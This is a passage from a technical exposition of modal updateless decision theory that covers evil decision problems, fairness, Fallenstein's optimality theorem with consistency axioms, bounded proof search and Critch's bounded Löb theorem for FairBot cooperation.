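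It would, and the theorem is that general. But the proton beam hits an algorithm whatever it chooses, so the world containing the beam is not extensional. The evil problem penalises an action, so an unrelated program that takes the same action as T gets the same second-best outcome, and a program almost identical to T gets the best outcome if it acts differently.

One could still try to tighten the definition of fairness, and in the discussion of drnickbone's post this was the most promising suggestion on offer. The arithmetic above makes it look hard. Let S be the sentence □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent but proves that it is not". For modal UDT, the evil problem is provably equivalent to this one:

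- U₁ ↔ (A₁ ∧ S) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬S)
- U₂ ↔ (A₁ ∧ ¬S) ∨ (A₂ ∧ S)

This version belongs to the same family as the consistency problem, with a different sentence as the condition, and it does not mention modal UDT. A definition of fairness that excluded the evil problem for singling out an agent would have to admit this version or also exclude ordinary problems about arithmetic. The same is true of every decision theory in Fallenstein's sense, because B never contains letters and so reduces to a combination of consistency statements.

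A different complaint is that the players don't have the same information. In drnickbone's variant of Newcomb's problem, every player except the TDT agent knows that it is not the simulated one. *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) attributes the problem to how a UDT agent locates itself in the world. Its "UDT anti-Newcomb problem" fills the boxes according to what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. A UDT agent looks for places where its own source code runs, so it takes the simulation for itself. According to the post, programmers know where their AI is, for instance inside a particular robot, and have no good reason to let it think it might be something else that shares its code.

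An agent might avoid this problem if it could tell itself apart from the simulated program. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* discussed two copies of TDT, Alice and Bob, whose source code differs only in a comment giving the name. If the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can safely take both boxes. But programs that distinguish themselves this readily may also stop cooperating with near-copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One commenter replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is different because each program faces an opponent identical to itself except for the name, and this symmetry should lead both to cooperate. Even if that works, each program still loses in the version of the problem that simulates it.

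### Telling the agent the answer

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the earlier work on FairBot, objected in the comments to Fallenstein's post that such problems rely on a computational trick. He compared a UDT agent with a CDT agent that beats it. The CDT agent has to think for longer to reach its decision, so it is no surprise that it does better. The problem contains a computation slightly too hard for the UDT agent, which could do just as well if it were told what the CDT agent decides.

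Christiano had earlier proposed a standard of optimality, then weakened it because a UDT agent with ten years to think can't be expected to match a CDT agent with eleven. Under the weaker standard, the UDT agent only has to match its rival after learning what the rival decides. If it does, the rival's advantage came only from knowing something the UDT agent didn't.

Much of this is right for modal UDT. Suppose the rival works out modal UDT's choice and takes the other action. When the rival takes action 2, this shows that modal UDT takes action 1, which is the missing sentence □□⊥ → □⊥. PA with that sentence added as an axiom proves f(2) = better, and modal UDT using this system gets the better outcome.

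Extra time wouldn't help modal UDT, though, because it already has a halting oracle and is limited by a missing axiom. The reply also fits poorly with the rival that always takes action 2. That agent does no thinking, and modal UDT learns nothing from hearing its decision, because PA can already prove what that decision will be. One can say that such a rival wins by luck, or because its designer knew the answer, but the weaker standard as Christiano described it doesn't distinguish luck from thought.

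Christiano asked whether any problem violates even the weaker standard, and then described one himself. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the big box is full exactly if a UDT agent would take only that box *after being told that the CDT agent takes both*. A UDT agent that has been told this takes only the big box and gets 1,000,000, while the CDT agent takes both and gets 1,001,000. Telling the UDT agent what the CDT agent does doesn't close the gap, because the contents of the box depend on how the UDT agent chooses once it knows this. Christiano had also wondered whether these problems need a world that reacts abruptly to small changes in the UDT agent's decision. This one doesn't, since the chance that the big box is full equals the chance that the UDT agent takes only that box.

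The same thing happens in provability logic if one tries to tell modal UDT what it will do on its own evil problem. Suppose its system includes the axiom "I take action 1", where "I" refers to the agent that reasons with this axiom. The system then proves that the agent does not take action 2, and therefore proves "if I take action 2, I get the better outcome". The agent finds this proof and takes action 2, which makes the axiom false. The axiom "I take action 2" fails in the same way, because it leads the agent to take action 1. One can truthfully tell modal UDT what a version of itself without the information would do, but not what it will do once it has been told.

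### Another agent, or another action

Saying that modal UDT loses on its evil problem implies a comparison, and Fallenstein distinguishes two kinds. A *physical* counterfactual compares the agent's result with what a different agent would get in its place. A *logical* counterfactual compares it with what the same agent would have got by choosing another action.

Modal UDT does badly on the physical reading, because the agent that always takes action 2 gets more from the same problem. It loses nothing on the logical reading, because if it had taken action 2, the problem's record of what modal UDT does would also have been action 2, and the two would still have matched. Fallenstein's test for what an action leads to gives the same result as the logical reading. The agent takes action 1 at world 0 and action 2 at world 1, so PA rules out neither, and each action comes with the worse outcome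 wherever it occurs. Both actions therefore lead to the worse outcome, the pair is fully informative, and modal UDT counts as optimal.

A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* gave a case that shows the difference without singling out one theory. The predictor flips a coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and fills the big box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The TDT player takes only the big box, which is full only on tails, and averages 500,000 dollars. The CDT player takes both and averages 501,000. (The commenter wrote 500,500, but the small box always adds 1,000.) If TDT agents took both boxes, the big box would always be empty and they would get only 1,000. The commenter concluded that in such problems "the best I can do is not necessarily the best anyone can do".

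drnickbone had asked whether a TDT agent that expected to meet these problems would want to rewrite itself as a CDT agent. In the variant with the announcement, it would gain nothing if the simulated agent rewrote itself too, because the simulation would then take both boxes and leave the big one empty. The physical comparison matters more to a person who is deciding which program to send into a particular problem. But a person who knows enough to make that choice well already knows f, and could send a program that takes the best action without any reasoning.

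The claim that modal UDT loses nothing also depends on how one writes the problem. If the problem runs a copy of modal UDT, it is natural to think that the copy would have acted differently had the agent done so. The arithmetical version contains no copy and rewards action 1 if S is true and action 2 if S is false. There it is natural to think that the facts of arithmetic would have been the same whatever the agent did, and that action 2 would have led to the better outcome. But GL proves the two versions equivalent, so Fallenstein's test must give the same result for both, which is that action 2 leads to the worse outcome.

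## Adding true axioms until the outcomes can be proved

When modal UDT fails because PA can't prove the right outcome, its designer can give it more axioms. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ added, gets the best outcome that any agent can get. This is compatible with the existence of evil problems because the designer picks the axiom after seeing the problem.

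Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares found the first version of the theorem during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. It concerned agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length. The theorem relies on physical counterfactuals. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein explains that they chose this kind because it seemed easier to analyse, although logical counterfactuals seem closer to what people care about.

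### Writing the stronger system with the same box

By the deduction theorem, PA + φ proves a sentence ψ exactly if PA proves φ → ψ. So the formula □(φ → ψ) states that PA + φ proves ψ, and the language of GL needs no new symbol. To strengthen modal UDT, one replaces each query □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) with □(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)) and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The U's still occur only inside boxes, so the agent still has exactly one behaviour on each problem.

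The only change to the table of worlds is that □(φ → ψ) is true at world n if ψ is true at every lower-numbered world where φ is true. Worlds where φ is false can no longer make □(φ → ψ) false.

In the problem where action 1 gets the better outcome if PA is consistent, let φ be ¬□⊥, which is false only at world 0. The agent that used PA alone failed because it took action 1 at world 0 and got the worse outcome there, so it could not prove "action 1 → better" at any later world. With φ added as an axiom, world 0 is no longer a counterexample. At world 1 every query succeeds by default, so the agent takes action 1 and gets the better outcome. "Action 1 → better" then holds at every later world, and the agent takes action 1 in reality.

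With the rewards swapped, the agent again takes action 1 at world 1, but gets the worse outcome. From world 2 on, it takes action 2 and gets the better one. It now makes different choices in the two versions, as it should. With the axiom, the agent also chooses correctly in the problem where action 2 always gives 5 and action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. It takes action 1 and gets 10.

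### Why the right axiom always exists

The axiom in Fallenstein's proof just states the true outcome mapping. Let F(i, j) be the problem's formula for outcome j, with ⊤ in place of Aᵢ and ⊥ in place of the other A's. It contains no letters, and it states that an agent which always takes action i gets outcome j. If there are m actions, φ is

F(1, f(1)) ∧ F(2, f(2)) ∧ … ∧ F(m, f(m)).

This is true by the definition of f. In the consistency problem, it amounts to ¬□⊥. In the evil problem built against modal UDT with PA, it amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥, the sentence that PA could not prove.

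Let j* be the best outcome that any action yields, and i* the first action, in the agent's order, that yields it. No agent can do better than j*, because every agent takes some action i and, the problem being extensional, receives f(i). PA proves each of the following:

1. φ → F(i*, j*), because F(i*, j*) is one of the parts of φ.
2. Aᵢ* → (Uⱼ* ↔ F(i*, j*)), because the problem is provably extensional.
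3. φ → (Aᵢ* → Uⱼ*), which follows from the first two.

The third line means that PA + φ proves "if I take action i*, outcome j* follows", which is one of the agent's queries. The second line requires extensionality to be provable, not merely true. φ is about agents that always take the same action. Modal UDT isn't one of them, so it can apply φ to itself only if it can prove that taking the same action as such an agent would lead to the same outcome.

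The search can't stop any earlier, for the same reason as with plain PA. Everything PA + φ proves is true, so if the search stopped at an outcome better than j*, the agent would receive that outcome, but no agent can do better than j*. If the search stopped at j* with an earlier action, that action would also yield j*, but i* is the first action that does.

This last step requires φ to be sound, not just consistent with PA. For example, □⊥ is false but doesn't contradict PA. Suppose we add it to the axioms of the agent facing the swapped problem, where action 1 gets the better outcome if PA is inconsistent. With PA alone, the agent takes action 2 and does well. With □⊥ added, only world 0 affects what the agent can prove, since □⊥ is true nowhere else. At world 0, the agent takes action 1 and gets the better outcome. At every later world, it can therefore prove "action 1 → better" from its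 axioms, so in reality it takes action 1 and gets the worse outcome. Its axioms are consistent, so it never finds a contradiction that might reveal the mistake.

### Knowing how a rival does

The agent doesn't need an axiom that states the whole mapping. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger theorem, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Let T be any decision theory, and suppose that T takes action i on some provably extensional problem and gets outcome j. If φ is sound and PA + φ proves both that T takes i and that it gets j, then modal UDT using PA + φ gets j or a better outcome.

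By extensionality, T's result also holds for every agent that takes action i, so PA + φ proves "if I take action i, outcome j follows". The search stops there or earlier, and by soundness the agent gets an outcome at least as good as j. The original theorem is the case where T always takes a best action. The stronger version also allows φ to leave the outcomes of all the other actions open.

The theorem also makes Christiano's defence of UDT more precise. He had argued that a UDT agent should match its rival once it learns what the rival *decides*, but the theorem requires the system to prove what the rival *gets* as well. The difference matters in modal UDT's evil problem when the rival is the agent that always takes action 2. PA already proves what that agent does, but not that it gets the better outcome. Once an axiom supplies that fact, modal UDT gets the better outcome too.

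His version of Newcomb's problem, where the big box depends on what a UDT agent does after learning the CDT agent's choice, is not a counterexample, because an agent with the further axiom that taking both yields 1,001,000 will take both and match the CDT agent. If the problem were rewritten so that the box depended on what *this* better-informed agent does, the agent would still take both, but the big box would be empty and the agent's axiom would be false. The theorem does not apply to agents with false axioms.

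### Consistency axioms are enough

A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, in which some consistency axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, with n large enough, always suffices. These axioms mention neither the actions nor the outcomes, so the designer doesn't have to write a special axiom for each problem and each rival.

They suffice because the nesting of boxes in a formula without letters limits how long the formula takes to settle on a truth value:

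- A formula with no boxes has the same truth value at every world.
- Suppose ψ keeps one truth value from world d on. If that value is "false", then □ψ is false from world d + 1 on, because ψ fails at world d. If it is "true", then □ψ can fail only because ψ failed at some world below d, so □ψ keeps one value from world d on.
- The other connectives combine the values at a single world, so they don't delay anything.

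Each level of nesting therefore delays the final value by at most one world, so the value of a formula with d nested boxes doesn't change from world d on. The axiom ¬□ᵈ⊥ is true at exactly the worlds from d on, so PA + ¬□ᵈ⊥ proves the formula if it is true and refutes it if it is false.

The formulas F(i, j) have no letters, and their boxes are nested no more deeply than those in the problem. So if the problem has at most d nested boxes, PA + ¬□ᵈ⊥ proves the entire true mapping, and the earlier proof works. Only the depth of nesting matters, so a problem with a hundred boxes, none inside another, needs only ¬□⊥. The bound can also be higher than necessary. For example, □¬□⊥ has two nested boxes but is already false from world 1 on.

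The normal form theorem leads to the same result. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) describes □⊥, □□⊥ and so on as acting like propositional variables. Adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ as an axiom makes the first n of these variables false, which gives a definite value to every formula built from those n alone.

The comment that reported the simplification originally called this fact an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note pointed out that Boolos had proved it. According to the same note, Fallenstein checked that the optimality result should also hold for modal UDT with the chicken rule.

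The simplification can fail for problems whose conditions are not formulas of GL. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, PA leaves some sentences of arithmetic undecided even with every ¬□ⁿ⊥ added as an axiom. If a reward depends on such a sentence S, these axioms don't let the agent prove which outcome follows from each action. The original theorem still applies, since the designer can add S or its negation, but the designer has to know which is true.

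### Climbing the ladder

Each consistency axiom in the series ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥, … implies all the earlier ones but does not follow from them. Fallenstein and Soares later wrote a program that computes modal UDT's choices and takes the position in this series as one of its inputs. For small cases, you can work out the choices by hand.

This example runs modal UDT with the added axiom ¬□⊥ on the evil problem built against the agent with PA alone. The problem has two actions and two outcomes, and the agent tries action 1 first. The agent with the added axiom gets the better outcome wherever its action differs from the PA agent's.

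| World | PA agent's action | Implication acted on | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 → better | 1 | worse |
| 1 | 2 | 1 → better | 1 | better |
| 2 | 1 | 1 → better | 1 | worse |
| 3 and later | 1 | 2 → better | 2 | better |

World 0 doesn't count, and at world 1 the agent happens to get the better outcome, so neither world refutes "action 1 → better". At world 2 the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get the better outcome, which refutes the statement from world 3 on. The next statement is "action 2 → better". Nothing refutes it, because from then on the agent takes action 2 and gets the better outcome each time. The agent therefore succeeds, unlike the PA agent.

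It then fails on the evil problem built against it. The next table shows the results on that problem for this agent and for one with the next axiom, ¬□□⊥. The weaker agent gets the worse outcome at every world because it always agrees with itself.

| World | With ¬□⊥: acts on | Action | With ¬□□⊥: acts on | Action | Outcome with ¬□□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 → better | 1 | 1 → better | 1 | worse |
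| 1 | 1 → better | 1 | 1 → better | 1 | worse |
| 2 | 2 → better | 2 | 1 → better | 1 | better |
| 3 | 1 → worse | 1 | 1 → better | 1 | worse |
| 4 and later | 1 → worse | 1 | 2 → better | 2 | better |

Every result has shifted by one world. The weaker agent takes action 2 only at world 2, whereas the PA agent took it only at world 1. The stronger agent now succeeds from world 4 on instead of world 3.

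For each n, the agent with ¬□ⁿ⊥ takes action 2 at world n + 1 and action 1 everywhere else on its own evil problem. In the ordered list of these evil problems, starting with the PA agent's, the agent with ¬□ⁿ⊥ gets the better outcome on the first n and the worse outcome on the infinitely many that follow.

### One step may not be enough

The first of these successes depended partly on luck. On the PA agent's evil problem, the true mapping holds at world 0 and from world 2 on, but not at world 1. The axiom ¬□⊥ is true at world 1, so PA + ¬□⊥ doesn't prove the mapping. The agent wins because it happens to try action 1 first.

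Suppose the agent with ¬□⊥ faces the same problem but tries action 2 first. It takes action 2 at worlds 0 and 1, action 1 at world 2 and action 2 at world 3. Action 2 gets the worse outcome at world 1 and the better one at world 3, so from world 4 on the agent can't prove either implication about action 2. It can still prove "action 1 → worse", so it acts on that and gets the worse outcome. With ¬□□⊥, the axiom given by the bound, the agent succeeds whichever action it tries first.

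Below the bound, adding a true axiom can even lead to a worse outcome. On the problem that rewards action 1 if ¬□□⊥ is true and action 2 otherwise, modal UDT with PA alone takes its default action, and it gets the better outcome if that default is action 1.

With ¬□⊥ as an added axiom, the agent takes action 1 at worlds 0 and 1, action 2 at world 2, and action 1 at world 3. Among these worlds, it takes action 2 only at world 2, where it gets the worse outcome. "Action 2 → worse" is therefore provable, and from world 4 on the agent takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome. Adding a true axiom has made the agent lose the better outcome, because it now has a proof about the bad action and acts on it. Adding ¬□□⊥ fixes this, as does every later consistency axiom, since they all imply the true mapping.

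### One axiom for each problem, or one for all

In the theorem's first form, someone who can write the axiom already knows f and could build an agent that takes the best action. The version with consistency axioms is more useful because the designer only has to count nested boxes to choose n, and need not know which action is best. A single large n also covers every problem up to that depth.

No single φ written in the language of GL covers all problems, because modal UDT with any such φ has its own evil problem. Adding infinitely many axioms avoids this limitation. *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021) defines a logic, GL_ω, that adds every consistency axiom to GL, and notes that GL_ω is sound for arithmetic. If modal UDT searches for proofs in PA with all of these axioms, it gets the best outcome on every provably extensional problem written in GL, because for each such problem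 one of the axioms is strong enough.

The single arithmetic sentence "for every n, PA does not prove □ⁿ⊥" would also suffice, because it is true and implies each consistency axiom. But it quantifies over n, which is not possible in a formula of GL.

Neither agent contradicts the theorem about evil problems. That theorem covers agents whose queries are formulas of GL, with the box read as provability in PA, and no such formula expresses these two agents' queries. Both agents still have evil problems, though these can't be expressed in that language either. If we read the box as provability in each agent's own stronger system, the table for the PA agent on its evil problem applies unchanged, and that agent gets the worse outcome.

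### Letting the agent choose

Ideally, the agent would find out for itself how many consistency axioms it needs. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" modal UDT, which adds one consistency axiom each time a search fails. Its later searches can prove that the earlier ones found nothing, because the added axioms state that the systems used earlier are consistent.

This doesn't help with the consistency problem if the first search uses plain PA. The important query is whether action 1 gets the better outcome, and the agent makes it first, with its weakest axioms. By the time the agent has ¬□⊥, it has moved on to queries about action 2. It then takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome, as ordinary modal UDT does.

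A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposed a different agent, which repeats the search from the beginning. It starts with PA and moves to a stronger theory if any action is ambiguous. This works on the consistency problem. PA proves no outcome for action 1, so the agent adds ¬□⊥ as an axiom, proves that action 1 gets the better outcome, and takes that action.

The agent fails on the problem where action 2 gives 5 and action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent. It adds a stronger axiom only when an action is ambiguous, and neither action is ambiguous here. It therefore stays with PA, takes action 2 and gets 5, although a stronger axiom would have let it get 10.

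The designer also has to trust the axiom, since a false one can ruin a good agent. Trusting the consistency axioms requires little beyond what the theorem already assumes. Suppose everything PA proves is true. If □□⊥ were true, PA would prove □⊥, so □⊥ would be true. PA would then prove ⊥, so ⊥ would be true, which is impossible. The same argument works for any number of boxes, so anyone who accepts that PA is sound should accept all the consistency axioms.

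An agent confined to PA can't follow this reasoning, because each step down uses a sentence of the form □ψ → ψ that, by Löb's theorem, PA doesn't prove. Adding a stronger axiom doesn't remove the obstacle. PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ doesn't prove ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, because ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true at world n and ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is false there. An agent that accepts only what it can prove will therefore stay at whatever level its designer chose.

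## A reward that depends on a long computation

A stronger axiom helps when PA cannot prove the right outcome, but an agent can also choose badly because PA's proof is too long to find. Modal UDT avoids this problem only by using a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, accept the oracle because they intend the agent to define what it means to choose the best action, not to be a practical algorithm. An agent running on a real computer has to limit its proof search.

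Leonard Savage, who built the standard theory of subjective probability, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). His theory requires a person's beliefs to respect logic and arithmetic. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must therefore compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The same objection applies to most theories of rational choice, which, according to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), assume that an agent can carry out every relevant computation.

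Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give an example with prime numbers. A decision maker sees a number n and can say "prime", say "not prime", or pass. A correct answer earns 1,000 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. The decision maker has no computer, because a computer could test primality quickly. Let n be 1,000,003, which is prime. Then the payoffs are f("prime") = 1,000, f("not prime") = −1,000 and f(pass) = 1. They are the same for every agent, and Peano arithmetic (PA) proves all three.

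### Putting a limit on the search

Suppose modal UDT considers only proofs of at most L characters and otherwise works as before. In the primality bet, it first checks whether PA proves "if I say 'prime', I get $1,000". If the shortest proof is longer than L, the agent doesn't find it. It also finds no such proof for "not prime", because one would lead it to give a wrong answer, and PA proves nothing false. The agent then considers the next best outcome, $1, and quickly proves that passing earns it. So it passes, as Halpern and Pass expect most people to do when n is large.

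Without the option to pass, the agent must choose one of the two answers. The outcome of each depends on whether n is prime, so the agent finds no proof of what either answer would lead to and gives its default answer, which may be wrong.

Because of the limit, the agent can miss a good outcome, but it never acts on a false proof.

Reasoning about itself would not give the agent a much shorter proof, at least for its first query. Suppose "if I say 'prime', I get 1,000" had a proof of at most L characters. The agent would find it and say "prime". PA could prove that the agent says "prime" by checking that one proof, and this second proof would not be much longer than the first. Together, the two proofs would show that n is prime. So if every proof that n is prime is far longer than L, the agent's first query has no proof of at most L characters.

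An agent can also limit the time it spends searching for proofs instead of the length of the proofs. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that lists proofs for t steps, looking for statements like "if I take action a, I get at least u". It then takes the action with the highest proven u. According to a comment on the post, agents with a time limit came first, and the halting oracle was an attempt to remove that arbitrary limit.

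Another commenter suggested that the agent instead keep narrowing the range of payoffs for each action and act once the ranges no longer overlap. This works badly on the π problem, where action 2 gives 5 and action 1 gives 10 or 0 depending on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. The range for action 1 stays at 0 to 10 until the agent knows the digit, and every known method of finding it takes at least about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. An agent that waits for the ranges to separate gets nothing in any realistic time, while the agent with a time limit takes action 2 and gets 5.

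Limiting the agent's search also makes the best action on its evil problem provable. The agent always finishes its search, so PA can prove what it does by tracing the whole run. The proof of the best action is too long for the agent itself to find, but a second agent with a large enough limit finds it and gets the better outcome. Christiano had a similar situation in mind when he compared ten years of thinking with eleven.

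### Searching for a proof or running the computation

A computer can check a formal proof, so the crudest way to find one is to check every possible text in order of length. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 20ⁿ texts of n characters. Suppose a machine checks 10¹⁸ texts per second, which is generous, since the fastest supercomputers perform roughly that many single arithmetic operations per second. Checking every text of up to 19 characters would take 64 days, up to 20 characters would take 3.5 years, and up to 30 characters would take about 36 trillion years.

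Useful proofs are much longer than that. One can show that 1,000,003 is prime by checking that it leaves a remainder when divided by 2 and by every odd number from 3 to 999, which takes 500 divisions. Even at 30 characters per division, which is optimistic for PA, the proof would have 15,000 characters. The number of texts of that length has about 19,500 digits. Yet a person could do the divisions in a day or two, and a computer does them in far less than a second.

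PA can verify each step of a computation, so a record of the computation can be turned into a proof. The agent would therefore do better to run the computation first and write the proof afterwards. It can't run the whole world program, because that program calls the agent. But the part that tests whether n is prime doesn't call the agent, so the agent can run that part and use the answer to reason about the rest.

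A short proof can be hard to find. Suppose a certain 600-digit number is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, and action 1 gives 10 if the smaller prime ends in 3. A proof can state the two factors, multiply them and show that each is prime. Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that every prime has a fairly short proof that it is prime, so the whole proof needs only a moderate number of pages. But nobody knows how to find the factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Even if the agent's limit on proof length is high enough to allow this proof, the agent may not have time to find it.

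Halpern and Pass use factoring in a similar way. A player wins 100 dollars for guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant knows the number but will reveal it only if the player factors the product of two large primes. If computation is free, talking to the informant is worth 99 dollars, since it raises the player's expected winnings from 1 dollar to 100. If factoring is expensive, it is worth little or nothing.

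Mathematicians don't know whether every method of finding proofs must be so slow in the worst case. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, the time grows only as a fixed power of n. Most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP.

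In practice, programs called SAT solvers find proofs in propositional logic by much better methods than checking every text. But Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues point out in *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability* that a solver's proof is not guaranteed to be close to the shortest. An agent that relies on such a solver and discards proofs longer than L may therefore miss an outcome that has a proof no longer than L.

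It can also be hard to show that a search will fail. This matters for proving what a limited agent does, because the agent reaches its second query only if the first has no proof within L. In *On Slicewise Monotone Parameterized Problems and Optimal Proof Systems for TAUT*, Chen and Flum ask how long an algorithm that can guess and then check its guesses needs to confirm that a sentence has no proof of length n or less. For each fixed sentence, such an algorithm can do this in time polynomial in n if and only if propositional logic has an optimal proof system, one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Whether such a system exists is an open question.

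### Axioms that shorten proofs

Adding an axiom can shorten the proof of something that PA already proves. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. Samuel Buss published the first full proof of Gödel's claim in 1994. A related result by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski (1971), which has a short proof, covers the consistency axiom ¬□⊥.

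For any sentence φ, PA + ¬□⊥ has a short proof of "φ, or PA is consistent", because the second half is an axiom. If a computable function limited how much longer PA's shortest proof could be than the shortest proof in PA + ¬□⊥, whenever PA has a proof, then a program could decide whether PA proves "φ, or PA is consistent" by checking every text up to the limit. But PA proves this sentence exactly when PA + □⊥ proves φ, and no program can decide what PA + □⊥ proves, because it is a consistent theory that contains PA. So no computable function gives such a limit.

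The axiom helps in the following decision problem. Action 2 gives 5. Action 1 gives 10 if no PA proof of a contradiction has n or fewer characters, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the full consistency of PA, this condition concerns finitely many texts, so PA can prove it by checking them all. Pavel Pudlák found in the 1980s that PA has much shorter proofs than this check. Up to constant factors, the shortest has between n/(log n)² and n characters.

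The lower bound comes from a version of Gödel's argument with length limits. Let R be a sentence stating that R itself has no PA proof of m or fewer characters. PA proves that such a proof would lead to a contradiction within some larger number d of characters. If PA also had a proof much shorter than m characters that no contradiction appears within d characters, combining the two would give a proof of R with fewer than m characters. R would then be false but provable, and PA would be inconsistent.

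Let n be 10¹², and let the agent's proof limit be a million characters. Leaving constant factors aside, the shortest PA proof of the condition has hundreds of millions of characters, so an agent using PA alone takes action 2 and gets 5. With ¬□⊥ as an axiom, the agent has the statement that no proof of any length derives a contradiction, and it applies this to proofs of up to n characters. Writing n takes only 40 binary digits, so the proof should fit easily, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

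The speed-up theorem guarantees that adding consistency axioms makes some proofs much shorter, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular problem. Nobody has a reason to think that these axioms make the proof about a remote digit of π short enough for the agent to find.

### A quick method that hides the cost

For problems written in GL, the table of worlds determines modal UDT's action without any search through proofs. Each boxed formula changes truth value at most once going down the table, and if none changes from one row to the next, none changes afterwards. With m actions, k outcomes and b boxed formulas in the problem, there can therefore be at most mk + b changes. The two-action consistency problem has at most five. A computer can fill in such a table quickly even though the agent it describes uses a halting oracle.

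Checking that a problem is provably extensional may take much longer, because the formula to check contains letters for the agents' actions. Deciding GL for formulas with letters is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

None of this helps with prime numbers or digits of π. PA proves that 1,000,003 is prime, so GL can only represent the statement as ⊤, the trivial truth. The same goes for a true statement about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. Someone would have to do the computation before translating the problem into GL. Box formulas state only that a proof exists, so results about modal UDT don't automatically carry over to an agent with a limit on proof length.

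### Self-referential proofs can stay short

The argument that two copies of FairBot cooperate used Löb's theorem and allowed proofs of any length. A modified form of the theorem carries over to proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives FairBot a limit k. The program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects.

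Two copies both cooperate if k is large enough, although they would seem to wait for each other until both searches run out, and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let t(k) be a computable limit that grows with k. Critch's theorem says that if PA proves □ₜ₍ₖ₎p(k) → p(k) for all k, then PA also proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. (PA here has an efficient notation that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations.)

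How fast the limit t(k) must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when PA has to prove that the proof exists. Critch expects this to lengthen the proof by only a constant factor in a well-designed system. In that case, t(k) only has to outgrow every multiple of log k.

The proof has four steps.

1. Choose a smaller limit g(k), which also outgrows log k. Construct a statement ψ(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
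2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. PA can then also prove that ψ(k) has such a proof. Together these give a proof of p(k), and for large k its length stays below t(k).
3. By the theorem's assumption, a proof of p(k) that short implies p(k). PA has now shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) holds. That is just what ψ(k) states, so PA has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
4. This general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, most of them for writing k, so for large k the result fits within g(k). By step 3, p(k) follows.

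For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" and t(k) is k. The assumption holds by definition, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of p(k) no longer than k. The resulting proof can be short because it doesn't include the steps of the search. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, no computer could check every candidate proof, but writing k takes only 333 binary digits.

Critch proves a similar result for pairs of different programs, provided each allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Earlier programs that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves would defect against a copy with an added comment. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size, so a programmer can't use it to determine whether a limit of a million characters is enough.

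Critch suggests that perhaps every theorem of GL has a version with length limits. That would make results about modal UDT easier to transfer, including the unwelcome ones, since a limit high enough to allow helpful self-referential proofs may also allow harmful ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead looks for logics in which an agent can trust its own reasoning without running into Löb's theorem. Whether agents based on those logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still open.

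### The optimality theorem with a length limit

The optimality theorem was originally about agents with a length limit. In 2015, Fallenstein called that version more complicated and planned to post it separately, but it doesn't seem to have appeared.

The core of such a theorem is easy to reconstruct from the version without limits. Suppose the added axiom φ states the true outcome mapping and PA has a short proof that the problem is extensional. Then PA + φ has a short proof that a best action leads to its outcome, however long that outcome takes to compute. If this proof fits within L, the agent gets the best outcome for the same reasons as before. In the π problem, for example, the designer would add the true statement about the digit as an axiom.

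The complications probably lie in the definitions. For computable agents, these have to specify how the world may run the agent while the agent only reasons about the world, how long each proof may be, and what counts as a fair problem when running times differ. One can't borrow the definitions unchanged from GL, because GL does not represent proof length.

The simplification to consistency axioms does not work here because no consistency axiom is known to shorten the proof about the digit of π enough. The designer would have to compute the digit first.

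### When to stop thinking

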